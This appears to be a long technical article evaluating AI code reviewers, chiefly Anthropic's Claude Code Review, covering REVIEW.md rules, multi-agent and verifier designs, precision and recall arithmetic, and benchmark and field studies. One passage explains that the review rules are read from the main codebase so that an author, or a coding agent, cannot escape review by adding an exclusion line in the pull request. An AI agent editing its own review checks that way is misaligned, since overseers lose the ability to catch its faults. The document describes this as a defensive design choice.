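| Log message has no order number | Nit | Nit |
| `refund` shows success after a refusal | Pre-existing | Pre-existing |

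The number of Important findings is the same, but one of them is different. The crash in the staff report is still a real bug, but the shop has chosen not to be told about bugs of that sort, so it will find out about this one when the report fails. The last rule only matters from the second review onward, where it would stop Claude from starting another round over the wording of a log message. It would still allow the finding that `pay` can report a failure after taking the money.

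These rules are requests in ordinary language, so a model can misread or overlook them. Anthropic says that a check takes effect more reliably in REVIEW.md than in a long CLAUDE.md. It also advises keeping REVIEW.md short, because length can make its rules less reliable too.

REVIEW.md can also direct the agents to documents that a person reading the diff wouldn't have open. In the course page's example, an insurer adds a claim status panel to its customer website and uses REVIEW.md to tell Claude to compare each change with the project's written plan. Claude reports that the panel requests fresh data every time the page redraws, although the plan calls for stored copies because the older system behind the website accepts only 50 requests a second. A test with one user might not reveal the problem.

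The service reads REVIEW.md from the main codebase and "never from the pull request's own changes", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026), an article on Start Debugging, a programming site that uses an AI agent to research and write. Otherwise an author, or an agent writing code for the author, could escape review by adding a line that excludes, for example, the payment folder. As a result, a team has to merge a new rule before it can see how it affects reviews.

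GitHub made the opposite choice for Copilot, its own AI reviewer. Copilot now takes its custom instructions from the PR's version of the code so that teams can try out new ones before merging them, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). Copilot also reads REVIEW.md, so if a team uses both reviewers, they may follow different versions of the file on a PR that edits it. Anthropic's choice is safer for a file that affects what gets checked.

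### Ratings

Each comment from Claude has a thumbs-up button for useful findings and a thumbs-down button for wrong or noisy ones. Anthropic counts the clicks after the PR merges and uses them to tune the reviewer. A click doesn't start a new review or change anything on the PR, and Anthropic doesn't promise that it will affect the next review in the same repository. A team that wants fewer Nits can edit REVIEW.md. The course page recommends that a team's technical lead rate findings and adjust the limit on Nits once a month.

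A thumbs-down on the log message could mean that Claude was wrong or that the developer didn't care, and Anthropic can't tell which from the click alone. Developers also can't rate a bug that Claude missed, because there is no comment to click on. For missed bugs, the Claude Code team uses past incidents. According to paddo's summary, it turns every incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. If the double charge had slipped through and customers had complained, the PR would have become one of those tests.

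### Reviewing before there is a pull request

The developer could have found the double charge before anyone else saw her code by running `/code-review`, Claude Code's local review command. It also covers edits she hasn't committed. The review runs in the background as a separate agent that doesn't share her conversation with Claude, and it reports its findings when it finishes. Depending on the model and the effort level, it also suggests ways to simplify the code or make it more efficient. On the Claude Code team, a second agent that doesn't share the first agent's conversation reviews the diff before a PR exists.

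The developer can set the effort from low to max. At low, the command reports only high-confidence findings. Higher levels cover more but include findings that are more likely to be wrong. A few false positives might be acceptable when changing payment code, but probably not when correcting a help page. The hosted service has its own review levels, which an organization sets for each repository.

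With `--comment`, the command posts its findings on the PR, and with `--fix` it edits the code to correct them. Claude Code's undo command may not reverse those edits if the review ran in the background, so Osmani recommends committing the work first. The `ultra` option runs a deeper review in Anthropic's cloud and can cost extra.

Until the end of November 2026, the local command ignored REVIEW.md, so the shop's developer could have resolved every local finding, opened her PR and then learned from the hosted service that she needed a test for lost replies. Anthropic closed most of this gap on November 30 with version 2.1.333 of Claude Code. Start Debugging reports that local reviews now follow the REVIEW.md in the top folder of the main codebase. The hosted service also follows REVIEW.md files in subfolders, but the release note doesn't mention those for the local command.

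Anthropic also offers an open-source code-review plugin for Claude Code that developers can run on their changes before pushing them. It is separate from the hosted service, so its published instructions aren't evidence of how the hosted agents divide the work or how much confidence is required to post a finding.

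## Why use several agents and a separate check instead of one reader?

When Code Review searches more widely, it finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms. A stricter check removes false alarms, but it also discards some real bugs.

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that get reported. The first review of the shop's payment PR posted four findings, all real, so its precision was 100%. It missed a fifth bug, in which `pay` can report a failure after the provider has taken the money, so its recall was 80%. If the service had also posted the false alarm about the missing card, precision would have fallen to 80% and recall would have stayed the same.

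A reviewer can usually raise recall by reporting more. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reviewer built at Alibaba with Claude Code's local `/code-review` command on 200 PRs, with 1,505 valid comments confirmed by engineers. Both tools ran Claude Opus 4.6. The local command posted 5,980 comments and matched 435 of the valid ones, while Alibaba's tool posted 889 and matched 301. A team that switched from Alibaba's tool to the local command would read 38 more comments for each extra match. Precision was 7% for the local command and 34% for Alibaba's tool, but the developers were testing their own product, and both figures may be too low because a real bug missing from the engineers' list counts as a false alarm.

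Whether an extra comment is worth posting depends on what it saves and what it costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its own reviewer:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm tries her patience as much as losing another 20 minutes would. If catching a bug now would save her two hours later, it is worth reporting when the chance that it is real exceeds 21%. For a minor issue that would save her only 12 minutes, that chance must exceed 94%.

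False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes ByteDance's in-house code reviewer, reports that developers who face many comments tend to ignore all of them, including those about real bugs. ByteDance therefore put precision ahead of recall, and OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall for the same reason.

### What a parallel search adds

Suppose one agent has a 40% chance of finding a particular bug. If five agents search and their misses are independent, there is about an 8% chance (0.6^5) that all five miss it, and about a 92% chance that at least one finds it. The second agent adds 24 percentage points and the fifth adds only 5. If all five always miss the same bugs, the chance stays at 40% and the team pays five times as much.

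Most cases fall in between, because some bugs are harder to find than others. Suppose an agent finds easy bugs 70% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and a PR has equal numbers of both. One agent still finds 40% on average. Five agents find nearly all the easy bugs but only 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran one reviewer up to ten times on each of 1,000 PRs from open-source Python projects, then had a language model merge the reports and drop points it judged wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, recall rose from 13.9% for one run to 30.4% for ten. If every problem had been equally easy to find and the misses had been independent, ten runs would have found 78%. The merging step may have dropped some real problems, but much of the shortfall probably comes from problems the model misses almost every time.

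The extra runs were still worthwhile because they more than doubled recall, and the published scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so the share of false alarms didn't grow. Most of the gain came from the first five runs, while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of runs. Five runs of the small model also did slightly better than one run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost 37% less. Single runs vary a lot in what they find. When the researchers ran one model five times, only 27 of the known problems turned up every time.

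Repeating the same search produces different results only through random variation. Giving the agents different tasks, as Code Review does, should make them less likely to miss the same bugs. Suppose there are five equally common classes of bug, and each of five specialists finds 70% of the bugs in its own class and 10% of the others. Each would find only 22% of all bugs, but together they would find 80%. They would have a 41% chance of finding a bug that belongs to none of their classes.

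Giving agents different context also helps. An agent that opens the file containing `charge` can find the double charge, but agents that read only the diff will miss the new key, no matter how many there are. The order of the material can matter too. *Bug bot efficiency*, a user's post on the forum of the code-editor company Cursor, quotes the company's description of an early version of its reviewer, Bugbot. That version read each diff eight times in parallel, with the parts in a different random order each time.

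Using different models gives only partial independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models made more similar errors, and two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of theirs. These were general test questions, so the rates for missed bugs may differ. Code Review's agents are all Claude models, so their independence has to come mainly from their tasks and the code each one reads.

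### What a separate check adds

Suppose the agents report 20 suspected bugs, of which 5 are real. Posting them all would give a precision of 25%. If a verifier keeps 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms, it passes on average 4.5 real bugs and 1.5 false alarms, and precision rises to 75%.

If three verifiers vote and their errors are independent, a majority accepts a real bug 97.2% of the time and a false one 2.8% of the time.

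| Check | Real bugs kept, of 5 | False alarms kept, of 15 | Precision | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 25% | 0 |
| One verifier | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 20 |
| Two of three must agree | 4.86 | 0.42 | 92% | 60 |
| All three must agree | 3.65 | 0.02 | 99.6% | 60 |

Recall falls whenever the check rejects a real bug. If the search finds 92% of the bugs in a PR, a single verifier lowers recall to 83%, a majority vote to 90% and a unanimous vote to 67%. Voting also triples the number of checks. Anthropic says that the cost of a review depends partly on how many issues need verification, so widening the search adds the cost of both the extra agents and the checks on the issues they flag.

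The advantage of voting disappears if the verifiers make the same mistakes. A false alarm that fools one verifier may fool all three, and precision then stays at 75% for three times the work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this problem in multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote couldn't pick out the right one. A parallel search can benefit from something only one agent finds, provided that the check recognizes it.

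A cheaper method is to skip the separate check and keep only the bugs that more than one search agent reports. The early Bugbot dropped anything that only one of its eight passes had found, but still sent the rest to a verifier. With five independent agents that each have a 40% chance of finding a bug, requiring at least two reports cuts recall from 92% to 66%. This requirement works especially badly with specialists, because the right specialist may be the only agent that notices a bug.

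### How well checks work in practice

Several studies measured results with and without a check. ByteDance added a second model that accepts or rejects each comment from the first. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested several reviewers and a validator on past code changes that had each caused a fault that cost the video company Kuaishou money. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) removed the verification stage from an agent that tests software for security holes, a task related to code review.

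| Study | Precision without check | Precision with check | Recall without check | Recall with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BitsAI-CR* | 57.0% | 65.6% | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B | 12.2% | 24.6% | 31.1% | 20.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 15.6% | 63.0% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| Lu and colleagues, Mistral Large | 8.9% | 12.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* | 35.3% | 47.1% | 20% | 25% |

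Precision rose every time. Recall usually fell, and the rise in the last row was too small to distinguish from chance. The Kuaishou percentages fit a set of about 45 bugs, so the drop from 31.1% to 20.0% amounts to only five bugs. With the smaller Llama model, the validator rejected almost every real bug the reviewers had found.

These checks were much weaker than the verifier in the calculation. ByteDance's figures imply that its filter kept about 87% of the real problems, close to the assumed 90%, but also about 61% of the false ones. Applied to the 20 suspected bugs, it would raise precision from 25% to only 32%. The filter also needed special training. When ByteDance tried the same two steps with models it hadn't trained for the task, the filter raised precision by at most half a percentage point.

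Even when a reviewer knows which line is suspect, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is real. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared several automatic checks on 848 possible vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents. For every 100 real vulnerabilities, a simple rule-based filter kept nearly all of them and 138 false alarms. A language model that read the lines around each suspect line kept about 90 real vulnerabilities and 60 false alarms. When the model read the whole function, it kept only about 64 real ones and 32 false alarms. The researchers ended up checking every case by hand.

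More evidence can help a reviewer catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Zeng and colleagues inspected 100 false alarms and attributed 48 to the reviewer not understanding the surrounding code. In one, the reviewer warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same change had created it with the right one. A verifier that looks up where the variable comes from can reject that warning without also rejecting more reports of real bugs. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

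Running the code is the most direct check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested a filter that runs both the original program and the model's proposed fix against a set of tests. Across 15 comparisons, the filter cut the false-negative rate, apparently the share of correct programs that the model judged faulty, by 7.5 to 67.3 percentage points. The method needs tests that cover the suspected fault. The shop had no test for a lost reply, so a verifier would have to write one or trace the sequence by reading the code.

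Alibaba's tool gives its checker only the diff, and the checker deletes a comment only if the diff contradicts it. Li and colleagues argue that this stops the checker from repeating the reviewer's reasoning. It also makes the checker unlikely to reject a real bug whose evidence lies in another file. But the checker would let through the false alarm about the missing card, because the code that rules out the crash is on the checkout page. Li and colleagues credit the checker with much of the tool's precision, but the comparison with Claude Code doesn't isolate the checker's effect, since the two tools differ in many other ways.

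### When one agent does as well

Several experiments found little or no benefit from adding agents. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared two multi-agent reviewers with single-agent versions on 328 changes to Java code. One multi-agent reviewer, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each look at one aspect of quality, such as security or naming. Its single-agent version put all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt. Language models graded the comments.

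| Design | Fully accurate comments | Comments that ask for a useful change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent with the same instructions | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Several agents with one specialist tool each | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

Most of the cost comes from tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The single agent did better than Hydra Reviewer on both measures with about a thirtieth of the tokens. In the second pair, the team of agents wrote more comments that were fully accurate, but fewer of its comments asked for a useful change, and it used almost ten times as many tokens.

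The experiment is strong evidence against splitting a small review among many agents by default. It is weaker evidence against a parallel search for bugs, because none of the grades measured how many bugs the reviewers missed. Also, all the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

*SWR-Bench* does count missed problems, and its results are also mixed. Repeated independent reviews helped, but a system whose agents play different roles and discuss the code did worse than a single model with a carefully written prompt. The multi-agent system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 9.2% across the models tested, compared with 18.7% for the single prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the multi-agent system did worse because errors passed from one agent to the next.

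*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to review 100 real PRs and compared its comments with those of human reviewers. Adding more Claude reviewers barely improved the F1 score, which was 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.503 for two independent reviewers, and 0.501 for three reviewers with a fourth agent to combine their reports.

Adding a critic to check a single reviewer's work at first lowered the score to 0.457. The two agents had to agree, and they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In one PR, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions so that the reviewer had to settle each objection by citing code. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the five. They wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same set of PRs, so the gain may be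 smaller on other PRs. But the number of agents stayed the same, which suggests that the rule about evidence raised the score.

The same reviewer and critic agents also helped fix bugs in real projects. A single agent fixed 71.6% of 500 bugs. Adding the reviewer and critic raised this to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether the single agent would have done as well if it had used the extra tokens for more thinking.

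*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens. It tested three families of models and five ways of organizing a team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use the text it was given was seriously impaired. Much of the benefit that other studies attribute to teamwork may therefore come from using more tokens.

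Cursor's experience with Bugbot also favors a flexible agent over a fixed procedure. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary on the company's forum, the biggest improvement came when Cursor replaced its set sequence of parallel passes and votes with an agent that decides where to look further. Cursor could then encourage the agent to pursue anything suspicious, while relying on tools and validation to keep quality high. The share of reported bugs that developers fixed before merging rose from about 52% to more than 70% over some 40 experiments, but the summary doesn't show how much of the increase came from this change.

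For Code Review, the case for a separate check is stronger than the case for several agents, if the check examines the code instead of asking for another opinion. Using several agents makes the most sense on a large PR, where a single agent may lose track of what it has read. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison between Code Review and a single Claude agent with the same budget.

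## How many real bugs does it find, and how often is it wrong?

Anthropic's performance figures for Code Review come from its own engineers' use of the service. In the March announcement, Anthropic gave four results.

| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| PRs with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% | PRs on which an engineer, or possibly Claude, made a comment of some substance |
| 84% of PRs with over 1,000 changed lines got findings, averaging 7.5 | Problems Claude reported, real or not |
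| 31% of PRs with under 50 changed lines got findings, averaging 0.5 | The same, for small changes |
| Engineers marked under 1% of findings incorrect | Findings that an engineer took the trouble to reject |

Claude evidently comments often, and engineers rarely object. But none of the four results shows how many of the findings are real bugs, or what share of the bugs in the code Claude catches.

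The results also appear to be out of date. When Code Review became generally available in October, Anthropic said it had improved bug detection and most reviews now took 6 to 10 minutes instead of 20. Yet 林 reports the same four results as in March. Such large changes are unlikely to have left the percentages identical, so the figures probably describe the early version.

### The rise from 16% to 54%

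Anthropic did not say whether the 54% includes Claude's own comments. If it does, those comments account for part of the rise.

The published figures don't show whether engineers comment on fewer PRs than they did before. Suppose they still comment on 16% of PRs, and Claude independently comments on 45%. Then 0.84 × 0.55, or 46%, of PRs get no comment from either, which leaves 54% with at least one. A rate of 45% for Claude is plausible, because it lies between the 31% for small PRs and the 84% for large ones. But the figures would also fit if engineers had stopped commenting altogether and Claude commented on 54% of PRs by itself.

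If the 54% counts only people's comments, the result is much more impressive, because engineers would be commenting on more than three times as large a share of PRs as before. They might be discussing Claude's findings. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing separate figures for people's comments and Claude's.

The 16% starting point may not be unusually low. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged PRs and reports that 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewers formally requested changes on only one PR in 23. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes developers about code changes, so it benefits if people think developers don't read them. A silent approval can also follow a careful review that found no problems.

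Anthropic also had no control group. By early 2026 its engineers were merging far more code and using newer models to write it, and either change could have affected how much there was to comment on. In a fair test, Anthropic would turn on Code Review for a random half of PRs and compare how many bugs from each half reached users.

### Findings on large and small PRs

The average of 0.5 findings for small PRs must include PRs with none, because a PR with findings has at least one. Small PRs with findings averaged about 1.6 each (0.5 divided by 0.31). If Anthropic calculated the average for large PRs in the same way, those with findings averaged about 8.9 each.

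Claude reports fewer problems per line on large PRs. Those over 1,000 lines average fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines, while small PRs average more than 10. Large PRs may contain more repetitive code with little to go wrong, or Claude may miss more when it has more to read, even though the service assigns extra agents. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

People have trouble with large PRs too. Reviewsaur estimates that reviewers give each line in a PR of over 1,000 lines a quarter of the attention they give each line in a mid-sized one. An automated reviewer may therefore be most useful on large PRs, where people are most likely to skim, provided its findings are real.

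The typical PR in Reviewsaur's 2026 data has 124 changed lines, and Anthropic gave no result for PRs between 50 and 1,000 lines. Anthropic also did not break the findings down by severity, so an average of 7.5 per PR could mean several serious bugs, or one bug and a handful of Nits. A reviewer that reported problems in every PR, whether or not they were real, would score 100% on the share of PRs with findings.

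### What "marked incorrect" leaves out

An engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can reject it, but can also just ignore it and merge. Suppose Claude posts 1,000 findings, and the engineers respond like this:

| What the engineer did | Findings | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the code | 550 | 20 |
| Marked the finding incorrect | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 441 | 181 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 |

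The engineers marked 0.9% of the findings incorrect, but 21% were false alarms. They changed code to address 20 problems that didn't exist, because adding an unnecessary safety check can be quicker than proving it unnecessary. They did not fix 260 real problems, perhaps because the problems were minor or the deadline was close.

Given that 0.9%, the share of false alarms among the 1,000 findings could be anywhere from about 3%, if every ignored finding was real, to 47%, if none were.

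The rejection rate also depends on how many findings the engineers rated, which Anthropic did not report. If they rated only 90 of the 1,000 and rejected 9, they rejected 10% of those they rated.

Anthropic probably has a more informative figure, the acceptance rate. The Code Review dashboard shows each customer its own rate, so Anthropic could publish the rate for its own engineers or an average across customers. Acceptance doesn't prove that a finding was right, but it requires a developer to act, whereas the rejection rate can be low just because developers don't click anything.

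### How an outside test works

To measure recall, a tester needs a list of the bugs a reviewer should find, which researchers call the ground truth. A benchmark for AI reviewers is a fixed set of PRs with such a list.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, describes how its own benchmark works. The reviewer gets a frozen copy of a PR, so the test doesn't depend on what has happened on GitHub since. It can search the whole repository, and it submits a list of findings, each with a location, a title and an explanation. A language model then judges the findings against the hidden list of known problems. It counts a problem as found if the reviewer identified the same underlying fault in the same code path, regardless of wording.

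Benchmarks use a language model for this because simpler methods fail. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program for building chatbots. A human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both noticed that the code would crash on a malformed keyboard layout, but they phrased it so differently that a standard measure of shared wording scored the pair zero.

Having people check every finding is slow. When the security company Forescout studied networking software, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validating the 312 possible vulnerabilities took about 80 more (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). The researchers confirmed 99 of them. Validation took about 15 minutes per candidate, and a benchmark may have thousands of candidates.

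The judge also makes mistakes. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts repeated 125 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 85.6% of them. If a judge were wrong 14.4% of the time in each direction, a reviewer whose true score is 80% would get about 71%, and one whose true score is 30% would get about 36%. Such errors make good and bad reviewers look more alike than they are.

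### Why the list of bugs is in dispute

The easiest ground truth to collect is the comments human reviewers left on the original PR. Suppose the colleague who reviewed the online shop's payment PR had left only one comment, about the missing order number in the log message. A benchmark built from that comment would count the missing order number as the PR's only issue. An AI reviewer that reported only the double charge would score zero for both precision and recall, although it had found the most serious bug in the PR.

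Experts can draw up a better list by studying each PR afresh, but they miss things too. *CodeReviewBench* includes a set of 50 PRs with 136 issues that experts have labeled. Each time someone went through the same PRs again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, and the list showed no sign of nearing completion. At least three AI reviewers independently raised each of 41 other concerns that aren't on the list. If all 41 are real, the list holds at most 77% of the issues in those PRs. The list also includes 6 issues that none of the 20 tested tools found.

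A third method is to plant bugs, so the tester knows exactly what was added. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, took 100 PRs from open-source projects and had a language model insert 580 problems. But DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* objects that nobody has shown invented bugs resemble the ones people write. A reviewer might also find a real bug that was already in the code, and the scoring would have to recognize it as real.

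DeepSource also sells a reviewer, but its complaint about vendors' benchmarks has some merit. Greptile's reviewer scored 82% in one test and 45% in another that someone else ran on the same repositories. Combining several benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because some of them reuse the same material. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* points out that tests by Greptile, Augment and the AI company Martian all draw on one collection of 50 PRs, so a tool that does well on all three has mostly been tested on the same code.

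### GitHub's ReviewBench

GitHub released its own benchmark, ReviewBench, in October 2026. It is separate from LangChain's benchmark of the same name. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as using representative GitHub PRs and a ground truth drawn from several sources, which should reduce the problem of relying on one reviewer's comments. GitHub used it to develop a rival to Code Review that it sells as part of Copilot.

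The benchmark contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. Pogorelec reported on December 1 that GitHub had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a budget of $3 per review. The best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs, and the two models together caught 66.2%. If the benchmark contains around 200 critical bugs, the gap is about ten bugs and could partly be luck.

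Opus 5.5 ran in GitHub's setup, with GitHub's instructions and budget. The result shows what a recent Claude model can contribute to a reviewer, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's service, which has its own agents and verification step. That service also generally cost at least five times as much per review at launch.

GitHub also ran live experiments on the three versions of its reviewer, Lite, Balanced and Max. Lite uses four AI reviewers and a vote. Balanced uses three reviewers and a fourth that checks their findings. Max uses eight reviewers across three models, also with a separate check.

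| Version | Where GitHub tested it | Estimated share of issues caught | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 1.4 million PRs, shared with Balanced | 57% | Just over one |
| Balanced | 1.4 million PRs, shared with Lite | 61% | Just over one |
| Max | 30,000 reviews at GitHub and Microsoft | 67% | About two |

Balanced had the highest precision of the three, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max is the closest to Code Review in design. Its estimated recall was 6 percentage points higher than Balanced's, and it posted nearly twice as many findings. GitHub tested Max on a different group of PRs, though, so the comparison is rough. The recall figures also depend on GitHub's estimate of the total number of issues, since nobody has a complete list of the issues in live PRs.

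### Tests that included Claude Code

Academic benchmarks give lower scores. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues turned human review comments into automatic tests. In their comparison with Alibaba's reviewer, Li and colleagues used comments that engineers had confirmed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started with bugs that projects later had to fix and traced each one to the PR that introduced it.

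| Test | Reviewer | Ground truth | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | Claude Code | 234 human comments on 184 PRs | 32.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code's local review command, with Opus 4.6 | 1,505 confirmed comments on 200 PRs | 28.9% |
| Pereira and colleagues | The strongest systems tested | 584 known bugs | About 33% |

None of these results clearly comes from Anthropic's hosted service. Li and colleagues tested the local command. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues identify their reviewer only as Claude Code and published in March, the month the hosted service came out, so they almost certainly tested the programming agent itself. The public repository for Martian's 50 PRs, *code review benchmark*, also lists Claude Code among the tools evaluated, without specifying the hosted service.

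The hosted service may score higher than this, because it uses more agents and the models have improved since the spring. But how much better it does than the local command is unknown.

### What Claude Code missed, and what the test missed

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues began with 671 PRs and 1,313 human comments. They kept only comments that raised a specific, checkable problem. For each, a language model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed after the developers addressed the problem. The researchers then gave the human comment to a coding agent and dropped the comment if the agent couldn't use it to pass the test. This left 234 comments, on which human reviewers score 100% by design.

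The study scored each AI reviewer by giving its comments to the same coding agent, letting the agent revise the PR, and running the tests. Claude Code's comments led to 75 passes and Codex's to 47. Comments from at least one of the four tools tested led to a pass on 97 of the 234 problems that people had raised, or 41.5%.

Some of those failures were due more to the test than to Claude Code. In one PR, a developer added a database field that held at most 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit. Claude Code noticed that 200 characters might be too few, but suggested raising the limit to match a similar field or documenting it. The test checked the source code for the other field type, so Claude Code failed.

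Tests of this kind, which inspect the program's text, made up 82% of the total. The other 42 ran the code and checked what it did. Claude Code passed 38.1% of those 42, the same as Codex and the open-source reviewer PR-Agent, so its lead over both came from the tests that inspect the text.

Claude Code also posted 1,336 comments, about four times as many as Codex. It posted 36 more comments for each additional test passed, close to the ratio Li and colleagues found between the local command and Alibaba's tool. If the human comments listed every problem, Claude Code's precision would be under 6%.

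The human comments weren't complete. Two of the researchers examined 92 comments from the four tools on six PRs and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. The standard was generous, since a comment counted if it suggested any improvement to the code, and six PRs is a small sample. Even so, the gap between 6% and 84% is too wide for human comments to serve as the measure of precision. AI reviewers mostly raise different issues than people do, so a team that replaces one with the other will gain some findings and lose others.

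### Bugs that really happened

Pereira and colleagues avoid much of this argument by using bugs that projects later had to fix. Those bugs were real, and somebody had missed them in the original PR. The researchers excluded bugs that a reviewer couldn't reasonably have detected from the code. They ran eight review agents on four models, along with Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. The strongest systems found about a third of the bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

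These bugs are harder than average because the set excludes those that a human reviewer caught before the merge. They are still the right bugs to test for a team that wants an AI reviewer to catch what its people miss.

The scores may even be too high. The benchmark takes its bugs from SWE-Bench, a well-known collection of problems from public projects, and models may have seen the fixes in training, which would make the bugs easier to find. According to *CodeReviewBench*, SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used selection from that collection, stopped being the standard test of coding ability in February 2026 after leading models reproduced its solutions word for word.

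Security benchmarks have the same weakness. Testers often use programs written to be insecure, such as OWASP Juice Shop, whose flaws have been public for years. *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers* (Harloff, 2026) reports that recall fell as low as 32.5% in a private test on bugs the models hadn't seen. Harloff co-founded the security company Dam Secure and has an interest in the result, but many others share the concern about public test material.

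Recall on one benchmark is also a poor guide to recall on another. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues compared the rankings of 11 tools on their 50 labeled PRs with rankings based on developers' behavior. The precision rankings broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical), but the F1 rankings, which combine precision with recall, did not. A claim that a reviewer finds 60% of bugs therefore means little without knowing which bugs it was tested on.

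### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Precision estimates from people who read the comments are more consistent. In *CodeReviewBench*, experts checked 150 AI review comments against the full diff, without seeing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7% were about real issues. GitHub's figure for Balanced was 75%. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' figure was 84%, but they counted improvements as well as bugs.

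By these estimates, between about a sixth and two fifths of comments are wrong or useless. The verification step could make Code Review better than the average tool, and Anthropic's engineers know their own code well. But an error rate under 1% would be at least 15 times lower than any of these estimates. It is much more likely that engineers leave most wrong findings unmarked.

### What developers do with the comments

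Field studies evaluate reviewers by what developers do after a review, rather than against a list of bugs. *CodeReviewBench* is the largest, with more than 500,000 merged PRs and 18 tools. Every day it collects PRs on which an AI reviewer has commented. A language model lists the reviewer's suggestions and the issues that developers dealt with afterwards, then matches the two. A suggestion counts as useful if it has a match. Some of the study's authors work for Greptile and Augment, which have published their own benchmarks.

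On more than half of the PRs, the only visible action after the AI review was the merge. Some of those reviews probably contained no findings. In other cases, the developer may have read the comments and disagreed, or never opened them.

A study's results depend heavily on how it treats PRs where nobody responds after the review. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves one comment on each of 100 PRs. Nobody responds on 55 of them, and developers act on 25 of the comments on the other 45. Developers then acted on 25% of all the comments, but on 56% of those on PRs where somebody responded. *CodeReviewBench* uses the second method for its standard rankings, counting only PRs with at least one human comment or commit after the review. This makes sense for comparing tools, but it overstates how much attention AI comments get.

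The highest published rate at which developers act on a reviewer's findings is still Bugbot's, at more than 70%, according to the company that sells it. The rate for most reviewers is probably much lower across all comments, including style suggestions.

A fix after a comment doesn't prove that the comment caused it. If a colleague and an AI reviewer both point out the same bug, the developer will fix it once and the AI reviewer will get the credit. Ignored comments are also hard to interpret, because a developer may agree that something is wrong but put off fixing it. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues therefore checked their measure against experts' opinions. Across 11 tools, experts generally gave higher accuracy ratings to the tools whose comments developers acted on more often.

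*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers merged 3,109 PRs, according to a summary by Li and colleagues. Developers merged 45.2% of the PRs reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In 60% of the rejected PRs with only AI reviews, the feedback had a signal-to-noise ratio below 30%, meaning most of it was noise.

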